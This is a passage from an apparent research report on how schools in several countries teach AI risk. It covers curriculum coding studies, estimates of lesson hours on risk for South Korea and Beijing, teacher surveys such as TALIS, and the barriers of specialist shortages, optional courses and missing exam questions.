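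Researchers have practical reasons to limit these studies to computing. Computing documents are more likely to mention AI by name. A citizenship text might cover fairness or accountability without mentioning AI, and the researcher would then face the same difficult decision as with "interwoven" content. Reading more subjects also takes much longer. Scoring 222 outcomes in seven courses takes 1,554 judgements, and scoring them in ten subjects in each place would take 15,540.

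A shorter list, of perhaps 20 outcomes, would make it manageable to check all the compulsory subjects for what every pupil should be taught about AI risk. Researchers would learn less about the technical content, but they would be much less likely to miss a lesson on deepfakes in the health curriculum.

### Which of the coded curricula have changed

The results of 2022 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. At least four of UNESCO's 11 countries have made major changes or additions since the survey:

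- **South Korea** has added AI to compulsory middle-school informatics, and its revised high school curriculum has been replacing the old one since 2025.
- **China** issued a guide to AI education for all levels of schooling in 2025.
- **The UAE** introduced its dedicated AI curriculum in the same year.
- **India** released a new module in October 2026, with two of its five units mainly about risk. The modules in the survey came from a different programme, the Atal Tinkering Labs.

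Singapore would probably answer the survey differently today, because it has offered AI for Fun modules since 2025. Grover and colleagues also report that a new computing elective for third-year secondary pupils, planned for 2026, would introduce AI.

The 2024 study is newer, but it may not describe England's current course. Mahon and colleagues used the March 2024 version of one exam board's A-level, and other boards' courses can differ. England's draft national curriculum will not replace the A-level, because the national curriculum stops at 16.

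The net effect of these changes on UNESCO's averages is hard to predict. India's module would raise the share for ethics and social impact, but China's new lessons on building AI agents could lower it. Later reviews may not resolve this, because some reuse UNESCO's data. *Literature Review on AI Education Programs and Guidelines from Leading Countries* (2024), for example, ends with an analysis of UNESCO's survey, so any agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

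### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Characterizing Security and Privacy Teaching Standards for Schools in the United States* (2025) codes official standards on a much larger scale, though only for the US and not specifically for AI. Of the 12,201 computer science standards it covers, 3,920, or about a third, deal with security or privacy, on topics from encryption to appropriate online behaviour. Coverage varies a lot between states and grades, and the standards often lack concrete examples of what to teach.

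The study recommends adding examples and updating them more often than the standards. This would suit AI risk, because a state could keep a standard on recognising fakes for ten years while changing the example from an edited photograph to a cloned voice.

Several other new studies compare guidance or policy rather than curricula, so they can't be used to update UNESCO's figures. Memon and colleagues coded guidance from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. They found algorithmic bias and data privacy in 97% of the documents, deepfakes in 50% and AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) in 22%. Most of the documents that discuss deepfakes or AI companions are from 2026 or have been updated since.

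Hawaii's document is two pages long and Illinois's is 408, but both get the same yes-or-no mark for bias. Some of the documents also share a source. Wyoming's copies word for word a template from TeachAI, a coalition of education organisations, and Utah and West Virginia adapted the same template. When many states mention a risk, some may have copied it from the same source without thinking much about their own schools.

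Memon and colleagues also describe two other studies of state guidance from 2026, by McCune and colleagues and by Rasheed. Both found that states present AI mainly as a risk to reduce, not as a tool to bring into classrooms. This could mean that pupils will hear plenty about risk, or that schools will have strict rules and few lessons.

*AI Education Policy* compares US and UK guidance by looking for recurring themes instead of checking a fixed list. This lets researchers notice themes nobody thought of in advance, but it gives no counts that others can check. In its preliminary results, US documents often emphasise innovation, preparation for work and worries about cheating, while UK documents more consistently emphasise safeguarding, child protection and data handling.

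The same study finds that nearly every US state includes AI literacy, but that the term's meaning varies from technical skill to digital citizenship. Gu and Ericson found similar variation in research. A coder who marked "AI literacy" as present in all of these states would be counting different things. In the UK, the term is more closely tied to citizenship and responsible use, which fits England's decision to cover chatbots and deepfakes in health lessons.

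The *2026 Blue Book on Global K-12 AI Education Infrastructure*, from AI-SLI, an institute at Beijing Normal University, compares China, the US and the EU on the legal force of their policies, their curriculum standards, their support for teachers, and their rules on matters such as data protection. It concludes that all three are starting to treat AI literacy as something every pupil needs, and that they emphasise ethics and responsible use over purely technical training. It also finds that all three lack a common standard for assessing AI literacy.

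The conclusion about every pupil is weaker for the EU than for China. AI-SLI supports it with the AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act, but AI-SLI itself says the duty requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to make sure that "relevant personnel" know enough about AI, which in a school means staff. The duty might help pupils indirectly, because a teacher who understands a system's errors can explain them, but it doesn't add anything to the curriculum.

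The comparison also lacks a list of what EU countries teach. AI-SLI used AI to search for sources and write drafts, and it marked unverified facts, including national AI curricula in the EU, as still to be filled in. The EU column therefore describes European laws and frameworks, not what a pupil in Finland or Portugal should learn.

### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly that ethics is a normal part of official texts on AI. It appears in 17 of the 21 curricula in UNESCO's table, and five of the seven computing courses cover ethical considerations in some form. Jeon's *Teachers' AI education programs* reports the same emphasis in ten US and South Korean documents on AI training for teachers. A ministry that wants to add AI ethics therefore has many models, but few of them show how much detail to include.

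Specific harms are less common, especially newer ones. None of the seven computing courses covers deepfakes, and only half of the US guidance documents mention them, even though researchers coded the guidance two years later than the courses. Even fewer of the guidance documents mention AI companions. Drafters seem to find it easier to include harms that a law or school policy already addresses, such as privacy violations and plagiarism.

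Bias appears in 97% of the US guidance documents, but six of the seven computing courses do not cover algorithmic bias. The difference probably has more to do with the texts' intended readers than with the countries. Nearly all the US documents address administrators and teachers, but only 22% address pupils directly. A warning about bias in such a document may be meant to help a district choose software, and the district can follow it without teaching pupils what bias is.

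## How many hours AI risk gets

Governments give official hours for computing or for AI, but not for risk topics such as bias, so any figure for the time pupils spend on risk has to be an estimate. For South Korea and Beijing, a rough estimate is between 2 and 24 lessons over nine years of school.

### The official hours

| System | Official hours | What the hours cover | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
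| **South Korea, primary** | 34 in total | All of computing | Every pupil |
| **South Korea, middle school** | 68 over three years | All of computing | Every pupil |
| **Beijing** | At least 8 a year | AI | Every pupil |
| **Hong Kong, junior secondary** | 10–14 over three years | AI | Pupils whose schools follow the advice |
| **India, Classes 9–12** | 20 in total | AI and computational thinking | Pupils whose schools adopt the module |
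| **UAE** | Shares the computing subject's hours | AI and the rest of computing | Every pupil, on paper |
| **Singapore, Code for Fun** | 10 | Coding, with little or no AI | Pupils in all primary schools; secondary varies |
| **Singapore, AI for Fun** | 5–10 per module | AI | Pupils whose schools apply |
| **Alabama** | One high school credit | Computer science, including AI | Every pupil, from the class of 2032 |
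| **Utah** | One course in grade 7 or 8 | Digital skills, with AI as one of 16 topics | Probably every pupil |
| **England** | None set for AI | – | Schools decide |
| **Finland** | None set for AI | – | Municipalities and teachers decide |

The largest numbers in the table are the least useful for measuring AI teaching, because they include other computing topics. Korean middle-school pupils get 68 hours of computing, mostly on subjects such as programming and data, while all of Hong Kong's 10 to 14 hours are for AI.

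*South Korea eyes AI future, but classrooms struggle to prepare generation* (Moon, 2025) reports the Korean figures as 0.58% of primary teaching time and about 2% of middle-school time. Primary pupils take practical arts only in years 5 and 6, so the 34 hours amount to about one lesson a fortnight for two years. High school pupils may get no computing, since it is an elective.

These hours are an improvement on what drafters proposed in 2022, when Jeong objected to a primary allocation of 17 hours. The journalist Han Jinju reported in *'2022 Revised Curriculum' General Public Hearing* that the draft set a standard of 34 hours for informatics, which schools "can" raise to 68 or more. Some people asked for a clearer standard, but the ministry kept the wording, partly out of fairness to other subjects. A middle school that still treats 68 hours as optional could give its pupils half the hours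 Moon reports.

Moon also gives computing totals of 374 hours for Britain, 405 for Japan and 212 for Beijing. These are hard to use because Moon attributes them only to "international education data". England, at least, has no official number of hours for computing, so the British total can only be an estimate of what schools do. The Beijing total can't be for AI alone, because Beijing's eight hours of AI a year come to 96 over 12 years of school.

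Beijing's eight-hour minimum is much better documented. It began in autumn 2025, and schools can meet it through a separate course or within other subjects, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025). It applies from the first year of primary school to the last year of senior high and covers about 1.83 million pupils (Yang, 2025, *Beijing semester kicks off with a scientific focus*). China Daily (2025) describes Beijing as the first provincial-level region in China to make AI teaching compulsory.

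Still, the eight hours of AI may not all be extra teaching time. A school that already taught pupils about data in information technology might relabel some of those lessons as AI. That would be within the rules, and it might be sensible, but pupils would learn nothing new from the relabelled lessons.

Extra hours usually have to come from another subject. Advisers to Japan's education ministry (MEXT) are discussing an "information" strand within primary schools' integrated studies and a new lower secondary subject, information and technology. The total number of lessons would not rise. Most subjects would lose a fixed proportion of their time from the third year of primary school onwards, but those with 35 lessons a year or fewer would be exempt. MEXT's *令和8年8月19日東京新聞5面「社説 情報教育の拡大 現場の疲弊招かぬよう」及び同内容の配信記事における事実誤認を含んだ報道内容ついて* (2026) gives these details and corrects a newspaper editorial that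 said each school would decide whether to cut other subjects by up to 15%. The ministry replied that the government would set the hours, though it has not yet done so.

The exemption matters for AI risk because it would protect the kind of small subjects in which ethics is often taught. A country that cut moral education or citizenship lessons to make time for computing could end up teaching more about AI but less about its harms.

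### An estimate for South Korea and Beijing

The hours of risk content that an average pupil gets can be worked out course by course:

*hours of risk per pupil = course hours × risk share × fraction of pupils who take the course*

The estimate is the sum of the results for all the courses. South Korea and Beijing are useful to compare because South Korea sets hours for computing as a whole, while Beijing sets them for AI alone. Both estimates cover the nine years from the start of primary school to the end of middle school (junior high in Beijing). The last fraction is 1 because every pupil takes the courses, and the risk shares are assumptions.

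**South Korea, primary (34 lessons).** These lessons probably include very little on AI risk. AI is only part of some practical arts units, and 권 (2026) reports in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'* that the 2022 curriculum contains nothing on hallucination, bias or the possible weakening of pupils' thinking. Kim Su-hwan, a computing education professor quoted in the article, calls the primary hours far too few. The low assumption is that 1% of lesson time goes to risk, about a quarter of an hour. The high assumption is 5%, nearly two lessons, for a teacher who adds material.

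**South Korea, middle school (68 lessons).** The high school version of the subject has five areas, including AI and digital culture. This estimate assumes that the middle school version divides its time equally among five similar areas. If a tenth of the AI lessons deal with AI risk and the digital culture lessons cover only older internet topics, AI risk gets 2% of the time. If half of the AI lessons and a quarter of the digital culture lessons deal with AI risk, it gets 15%.

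Beijing's eight AI lessons a year add up to 72 over nine years. The city's outline has three focus areas: understanding AI, applying it, and ethics and social responsibility (Yang, 2025, *Beijing schools to launch AI classes*). If teachers divide the time equally and spend all of the ethics and social responsibility portion on risk, then risk gets a third of the lessons. Miao instead shows ethics as one of four strands, which would make the share a quarter. The low assumption is 5%, for a school that teaches its AI hours within science or information technology classes and rarely gets to ethics.

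The sums are then short:

- **South Korea, low:** 34 × 0.01 + 68 × 0.02 = 1.7 lessons
- **South Korea, high:** 34 × 0.05 + 68 × 0.15 = 11.9 lessons
- **Beijing, low:** 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 lessons
- **Beijing, high:** 72 × 1/3 = 24 lessons

The table converts these lessons to clock hours so they can be compared with total schooling. A Korean "hour" is a lesson of 40 minutes in primary school and 45 in middle school. The table uses 45 minutes throughout, which slightly overstates the time in primary school. Compulsory teaching time over primary and lower secondary school averages roughly 7,600 hours across the OECD.

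| | Lessons on risk | Clock hours | Part of 7,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea, low** | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.02% |
| **South Korea, high** | 11.9 | 8.9 | 0.12% |
| **Beijing, low** | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.04% |
| **Beijing, high** | 24 | 18 | 0.24% |

The OECD figure is only a benchmark, especially for Beijing, but using a different one makes little difference. Moon's percentages imply that a Korean pupil has about 9,260 lessons in these nine years (34 / 0.0058 plus 68 / 0.02). The high Korean estimate is 0.13% of that, almost the same share as in the table.

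At six lessons a day, the highest of the four results is four school days in nine years, and the lowest is less than a third of one day. That might be enough time to show a class a chatbot inventing a fact, but it isn't enough to return to the topic as pupils get older and start using AI for different things. In a 2025 Korea Press Foundation survey that 권 cites, 51.2% of Korean primary pupils said they had already used AI.

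Beijing's figure is about twice Korea's in both cases. Beijing requires fewer lessons, but all 72 are supposed to be about AI. The ranges overlap a lot, though, so a Korean pupil with an interested teacher could easily get more time on AI risk than a Beijing pupil without one.

The uncertainty in these estimates comes far more from the share of time spent on risk than from the total hours. In each system, the high estimate of that share is about seven times the low one, while the Korean hours are uncertain by at most a factor of two. A ministry could reduce the guesswork by publishing the hours for each unit of its AI course, which textbook writers presumably work out anyway.

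### Courses that only some pupils take

The sums leave out electives because they come after middle school, but electives show how the average can mislead. Suppose a high school AI course has 60 lessons and a risk share of 20%, and 10% of pupils take it. The course adds 60 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.2 lessons, to the average, even though one pupil in ten gets 12 lessons on risk and the rest get none.

India's module has the same problem, but with schools instead of pupils. If the five units that Mehta describes take equal time, each gets four hours. The two that are mainly about risk then get eight hours, or 40% of the module, not counting the final unit on responsible use. A pupil at a school that adopts the module would get three times the low estimate for Beijing (2.7 clock hours) in a single course, but about a third of Indian pupils would have to take it for the national average to reach that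 estimate.

If the 16 topics in Utah's digital skills course got equal time, AI would take up about 6% of the course. Misinformation, media manipulation and addictive media use are separate topics, so AI risk could get a larger share if teachers use AI examples when covering them.

### A check against Oak's lessons

England sets no hours for AI, but schools there can use ready-made lessons. Oak National Academy's *Using data science and AI tools effectively and safely* is an eight-lesson computing unit for Year 10 (ages 14 to 15). The first four lessons introduce AI in daily life, the uses of different kinds of AI, chatbots, and how to get good results from them. The last four cover biased and inaccurate systems, image generators, deepfakes, and ways to reduce AI's risks.

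Judging by their titles, three of the eight lessons (38%) are about risk, covering bias, deepfakes and reducing risks. The true share is probably somewhat higher. According to the unit's description, pupils will learn to use the tools "whilst considering the associated risks", and lessons on getting the most out of a chatbot would probably warn pupils that it makes things up. If half of each of the two chatbot lessons and the image generator lesson also dealt with risk, the share would be 56%.

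Three lessons in eight is close to the high assumption for Beijing and to the two units in five in India, so a third is a realistic share for an AI course whose writers take risk seriously. That is well above the average of 12% that UNESCO's survey found for ethics and social implications in 2022. For Beijing, 12% would mean about nine lessons, or one a year, which is probably a better single estimate than either end of the range.

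Oak's unit is one of 46 in its secondary computing sequence. If the others are about as long, the sequence has 368 lessons, and the three on AI risk make up 0.8% of them. The real share could be larger, because other units may touch on AI as well. Even so, the low assumption for Korean middle schools (2%) looks less pessimistic, since a course can treat AI risk quite thoroughly in one unit and still spend about 1% of its time on it.

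The unit can't fill the gap in the table for England. Oak's materials are optional, and a school needs a Year 10 computing lesson to teach them in. Pupils who don't take the GCSE may not have one. If a fifth of pupils took the unit, it would add 0.6 of a lesson to the national average.

### What the estimate misses

The biggest omission is probably time spent on AI risk in subjects other than computing. Korean pupils take moral education for seven of the nine years in the estimate. One lesson on AI ethics in each of those years would add seven lessons and raise the low estimate from 1.7 to 8.7. A comparison of computing hours would also leave out England's health lessons on chatbots and Singapore's lessons on cyber wellness. Including these subjects would require estimating the share of each one's time spent on AI risk, and there is even less evidence for that than for computing.

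Some of the hours will also never be taught. Moon reports that many Korean schools assign AI lessons to teachers of other subjects, or share one computing teacher among as many as ten schools. Universities admit only 434 trainee computing teachers a year, 11 more than in 2021, so the shortage won't ease quickly. Risk content may lose more time than the rest, because AI and digital culture come fourth and fifth of the five areas in Jeon and Kim's guide, after computing systems, data and programming. If teachers follow that order and run out of time in the summer or winter, they will drop the lessons that the estimate counts.

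Beijing spreads its eight hours over science, information technology and practical activities, which makes them easy to overcount. For example, a science teacher who lets pupils identify leaves with an app could record an hour of AI.

The estimate also misses risk content taught in technical lessons. An exercise in which a class makes an image classifier fail will probably appear in the timetable as an hour on data. If six of the 68 Korean middle-school lessons each spent 15 minutes on such failures, they would add two lessons of risk content, more than the whole low estimate.

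The count could also be too high, since some of Beijing's ethics lessons may have little to do with risk. The Oak lesson on risk mitigation could cover anything from checking a chatbot's sources to keeping control of a powerful system. These topics would count the same in hours but leave pupils worried about very different things.

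## Surveys and inspections of what is taught

The estimates of lesson time for South Korea and Beijing assume that schools teach what is on the timetable. Surveys and inspections could test this, but most surveys on AI in schools cover teachers' use of AI or training in it, not whether they teach pupils about its risks, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It suggests that many pupils miss risk content even where a curriculum includes it, because schools lack specialist computing teachers, pupils can drop the subject, and exams rarely cover AI.

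### The OECD's survey of teachers

The OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) is the largest international survey of teachers. The 2024 round covered about 280,000 teachers in 55 education systems, according to SSTUWA, a teachers' union in Western Australia. Australia, Brazil, Finland, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the US took part, with China represented only by Shanghai (OECD, 2025). England, Hong Kong, India and Kenya did not take part.

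Teachers said whether they had used AI in the past year to teach or to help pupils learn. Those who had used it said what for, and the others said why not. All of them also said whether they agreed with statements about AI's benefits and dangers (OECD, *Teaching for today's world*). Singapore's sample had about 3,500 teachers (Ministry of Education, *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development*, 2025), and Australia's had 6,040 in 359 schools (Teacher magazine, *TALIS 2024*).

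This table gives the main results for lower secondary teachers. The training figures come from the Singaporean ministry and OECD's *Developing teacher expertise*, and those for South Korea and Finland come from the OECD's notes on each country (2025).

| System | Used AI in the past year | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 75% | 76% had training on AI |
| **UAE** | About 75% | More than 60% had training on AI |
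| **Australia** | 66% | Use was 19 percentage points lower among primary teachers |
| **South Korea** | 43% | More than 60% had training on AI; 76% of non-users lacked the skills to teach with it |
| **Finland** | 27% | 81% of non-users lacked the skills to teach with AI |
| **OECD average** | 36% | 38% had training on AI; 75% of non-users lacked the skills to teach with it |

None of these figures measures how many pupils learned about AI risk. Suppose one teacher asks a chatbot to plan a lesson on volcanoes, and another has a class sort printed photographs into real and fake. The first teacher counts as an AI user and the second doesn't, but only the second has taught anything about AI's harms. Among the teachers who used AI, 68% used it to learn about or summarise a topic and 64% to plan lessons or activities, as the first teacher did.

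The questions on AI's dangers are more relevant, since teachers are unlikely to warn pupils about a problem they don't believe in. About 66% of teachers across the OECD think AI gives wrong or unsuitable recommendations, according to Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*. Seven in ten think it lets pupils pass off others' work as their own, but only about four in ten agree that it may amplify bias or put privacy at risk. Teachers therefore seem more willing to cover false answers and cheating than bias, although many of the official texts describe bias in more detail than any other harm.

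In most school systems with data for both levels, fewer primary than lower secondary teachers agreed that AI gives wrong recommendations or amplifies bias. This may only mean that younger pupils use AI less, so their teachers see fewer problems. But Hong Kong's trial topics and the new American computing standards both introduce the topic of biased data in primary school, and they depend on teachers who think the topic matters.

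The results on training are also hard to interpret. The OECD asked about training in the use of AI "for teaching and learning", which could include a single afternoon on writing quizzes with a chatbot. About 29% of teachers reported a high need for such training, more than for any other topic, and in Shanghai more than half did. Teachers who had taken the training were less likely to report a high need for more in about half of the systems, but more likely to in eight. The OECD suggests that the training may have been poor, or that it made teachers aware of how much they had left to learn.

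Finland's results are the most worrying, because its curriculum relies on every teacher to develop pupils' digital skills. The share of Finnish teachers who took part in training on digital tools fell by 25 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, while the OECD average rose by 12. Only 27% of Finnish teachers said that their recent training of any kind had improved their teaching much, compared with 55% across the OECD. They wanted more training on AI more often than on any other topic, but only 23% reported a high need for it. Some of the others may already know enough or think of AI as another teacher's job.

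The OECD warns that TALIS relies entirely on teachers' own reports, which culture can influence, so comparisons between countries need care. A gap as large as that between Singapore and Finland is probably real, but South Korea's lead of seven percentage points over the average is weaker evidence of a real difference.

### Tests of pupils' digital skills

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests pupils directly, at about age 14, on computer tasks such as finding information and judging whether to trust it. South Korea, Finland and the US took part in the 2023 round, but England, Australia and Singapore did not.

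The second of these skills is useful for checking a chatbot's answers. But the 2023 round took place soon after ChatGPT's release, so its results reveal little about lessons on chatbots. A good score also doesn't show whether a pupil learned to spot unreliable websites at school or from someone else, such as an older sister.

The media and AI literacy test planned for PISA 2029 should be closer to the subject. It would place 15-year-olds in a simulated online environment with tools that imitate the internet, social media and generative AI. It is meant to measure how well they judge the credibility of what they find and how responsibly they use and share it. This would cover AI's limits and some of its harms, such as misinformation, but probably not severe AI risk.

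The results are unlikely to be available before 2030, and some countries may not take this part of PISA. The scores will also measure what pupils can do rather than what schools taught them. Pupils in PISA usually answer a questionnaire about their schooling, so the OECD could ask whether a teacher has ever shown them an AI system making a mistake. The answers would be more useful than the scores for comparing curricula.

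### Lessons in England

Inspectors' reports on individual English schools are a poor guide to whether health lessons cover chatbots. For computing, Ofsted's *Research review series* (2022) gathers evidence on what schools taught before ChatGPT. It summarises other people's research rather than inspection findings. Ofsted planned to examine actual teaching for a later report.

The review still contains some of the clearest evidence that statutory content can fail to reach pupils. Average teaching time for computing at key stage 3 (ages 11 to 14) fell from an hour a week in 2012 to just over 45 minutes in 2017. Over a 38-week school year, pupils lost about nine hours, more than Oak National Academy's eight-lesson unit on AI would need. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, had judged that even an hour a week was too little to teach the curriculum.

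The situation is worse at key stage 4 (ages 14 to 16). The national curriculum includes computing for all pupils at this age, but those who don't take a computing qualification get little timetabled teaching in it. They are therefore likely to miss the statement on how changes in technology affect safety, which fits AI better than any other in the current curriculum. Schools may have found more time for computing since 2017, but no change to the curriculum has required them to.

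More recent evidence comes from discussions that the Raspberry Pi Foundation and the University of Cambridge held in Manchester, London and Cambridge in spring 2026. The student groups included 14- to 18-year-olds who were taking computer science and others who had dropped it. Eighteen computing teachers attended separate workshops.

One London student wanted to understand how AI works and "not just be told not to use it". Some schools may be giving pupils rules about AI instead of lessons, but a few focus groups can't show how common this is. Teachers who attend a workshop on curriculum reform are also probably keener on the subject than most, and the foundation promotes computing education. The groups are more useful for finding out what pupils feel they lack. Some students said they weren't confident in practical digital skills, even though they used technology all the time.

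The Current Affairs Education Commission's survey, published in December 2026, is much larger. It covered 6,901 pupils in Years 5 to 12 and 565 teachers at 60 schools, according to *Schools need support to tackle the algorithmic curriculum* (2026) by Flora Letanka, one of the commissioners. The commission wanted to know how schools help pupils understand and navigate the news. This overlaps with lessons on deepfakes and misinformation, but pupils who have learned to check a headline may not have been taught why chatbots invent facts.

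### Teacher training in the United States

The 2025 federal order on AI in schools called for "comprehensive AI training for educators", according to *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). The EdWeek Research Center found that 13% of US teachers had received any training on AI in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025 (Langreo, 2025). The last figure comes from a nationally representative survey of 693 educators.

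However, teachers needed only one session to be counted in the 50%, and the question was about using AI in their own work. A teacher who spent an hour learning to write emails to parents with a chatbot would count, even without learning how to explain biased data to a class.

Teachers' use of AI has grown faster than their training in it. The share of US teachers who used AI tools in their work rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026). If both results are accurate, at least 11% of teachers were using AI without a single training session on it. Because use has risen so quickly, the 2024 TALIS figures are probably well below current use in many countries.

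Pupils' chances of having a teacher trained in AI depend partly on their school. In December 2024, 58% of public schools where more than three-quarters of pupils were students of color had offered staff training on AI, compared with 75% of schools where no more than a quarter were (Child Trends' *Fewer AI trainings in schools serving students of color*). RAND found a similar gap in 2023–24, when 13% of principals in the poorest schools and 25% in the least poor reported guidance on AI. Neither result is about lessons, but a state that adds AI risk to its standards will find teachers least prepared in the poorest schools and those with the most students of color.

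### Brazil, without an AI curriculum

Teachers in Brazil have no official instructions to cover AI. Florentino, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for All*, surveyed 346 educators there between October 2024 and February 2025, about three-quarters of them teachers. About 78% considered it essential to teach pupils about the ethics of AI, and 74% stressed the importance of teaching them to evaluate AI-generated information critically. But 51% had never taken a course on AI in education and wanted to, and 80% rated their own knowledge as basic or lower.

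Many teachers support the same content that Hong Kong and India have written into official documents, so the lack of a curriculum doesn't seem to come from teachers being uninterested. To teach this content, they would have to work out the lessons themselves.

The sample probably makes Brazilian teachers look better prepared than they are. Florentino and colleagues used an online form, and more than 80% of respondents had a postgraduate degree, compared with about 48% of Brazilian teachers. The study's 5% margin of error assumes a random sample, but people who choose to answer a questionnaire on AI are likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. And the questions were about what pupils *should* learn, so a teacher could rate a topic "essential" without ever having taught it.

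The corporate foundation Fundação Telefônica Vivo (2025) comes closer to measuring lessons. Brazil's national computing curriculum, which schools were supposed to start using in 2024 and adopt fully by 2026, covers critical thinking, safety and the ethical use of technology. The foundation found that a considerable share of pupils still got no guidance from their teachers on checking information or protecting personal data online. These topics are older and more familiar than AI, so a new line on chatbots in the same curriculum could easily fail to reach many pupils too.

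Teachers' own use of AI doesn't fill the gap. *Inteligencia artificial en las escuelas* (Arias Ortiz and Giambruno) reports from the TALIS data that most teachers in Latin America already experiment with AI, mainly to learn, prepare lessons and create materials. Pupils may see the resulting worksheets without learning whether or how the teacher checked them for mistakes.

### Too few specialists, optional courses and no exam question

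The shortage of specialist teachers is the best-documented reason that AI content in the curriculum doesn't get taught in lessons. In a 2017 UK survey, 46% of secondary computing teachers had a qualification in computing or a related subject. According to Ofsted, teachers with a relevant qualification beyond A-level taught just under half of computing hours in England's secondary schools in 2018 and 2019, whereas specialists taught most hours in other core academic subjects. England missed its recruitment targets for computing teachers for several years from 2014 but met them in 2020–21. South Korea has a similar shortage.

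A non-specialist can teach a good lesson from a ready-made pack, but has difficulty when a pupil asks why a chatbot got a date wrong after giving the right one a minute earlier. A teacher who can't answer may avoid the topic next year.

Specialists also can't reach pupils who have left the subject. In 2018, nearly 80% of Year 11 pupils in England were at schools that offered GCSE computer science, but far fewer took it. Another 7.6% were at schools that offered no computing qualification at key stage 4. Girls made up only 21% of GCSE computer science entries in 2021.

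Entries for GCSE computing fell in 2026. Myles McGinley, who runs the exam board Cambridge OCR, warned that AI might be putting students off but said the subject was "more important than ever" (Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026)). Some students may think there is little point in learning to program if AI can do it for them.

The current GCSE does not cover AI, so the fall has probably had little effect so far on how much pupils are taught about AI risk. It would matter more if it continued until the new GCSE starts in 2029. Pupils who drop the subject also lose the class most likely to include lessons on AI, whether or not the curriculum requires them.

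The lack of exam questions on AI risk is the hardest cause to measure. A student could probably get full marks in GCSE computer science today without knowing that AI systems make mistakes, and the health lessons that cover chatbots have no exam.

An exam question would give schools a reason to teach the topic, but it could also narrow what they teach. If the question were always "Give two examples of bias in AI", teachers would have good reason to teach two examples and move on. The OECD's test in 2029 might narrow teaching less, because individual pupils get no grade from it. But the lack of a grade also gives teachers who are preparing pupils for exams little reason to change their lessons.

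Lack of training is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. A ministry can run a course for existing teachers on AI's limits within a year, while training new computing teachers takes longer and the best graduates can earn more elsewhere. But pupils with no computing on their timetable would still have no lesson in which to learn about those limits.

### What teachers and pupils can report

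A survey that asked directly about lessons on AI risk could still get unreliable answers. Teachers may overstate what they cover, especially if the curriculum requires it and their ministry is running the survey. They may also count a passing remark as a lesson. Pupils have less reason to exaggerate, but a 15-year-old may not remember a class on training data from two years earlier.

Researchers can narrow the range of estimates by surveying teachers and pupils in the same schools, as the Current Affairs Education Commission did for news. Suppose 70% of pupils have a teacher who reports covering deepfakes this year, but only 40% of pupils remember a lesson on them. The share who were taught about deepfakes is probably between the two. If only 5% remember a lesson, it was probably very short or never taught.

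The share of teachers who cover a topic is different from the share of pupils who learn about it. If one computing teacher in a school with 40 teachers gives every pupil a lesson on AI bias, a survey of the teachers would show that only 2.5% had covered the topic. In a country like Finland, where any teacher might cover it, a much higher percentage of teachers could do so and many pupils could still miss it.

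The wording of the question matters just as much. A pupil who had used a chatbot to practise French would answer yes to "Have you learned about AI at school?" "Has a teacher shown you a wrong answer from an AI system and explained why it was wrong?" is narrower, and a pupil is more likely to remember the example. Separate questions on deepfakes, biased data and loss of human control would show which of these risks schools cover.

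Researchers could also look at lesson plans and pupils' exercise books. These don't depend on memory, though a good class discussion about whether to trust a chatbot may leave no written record.
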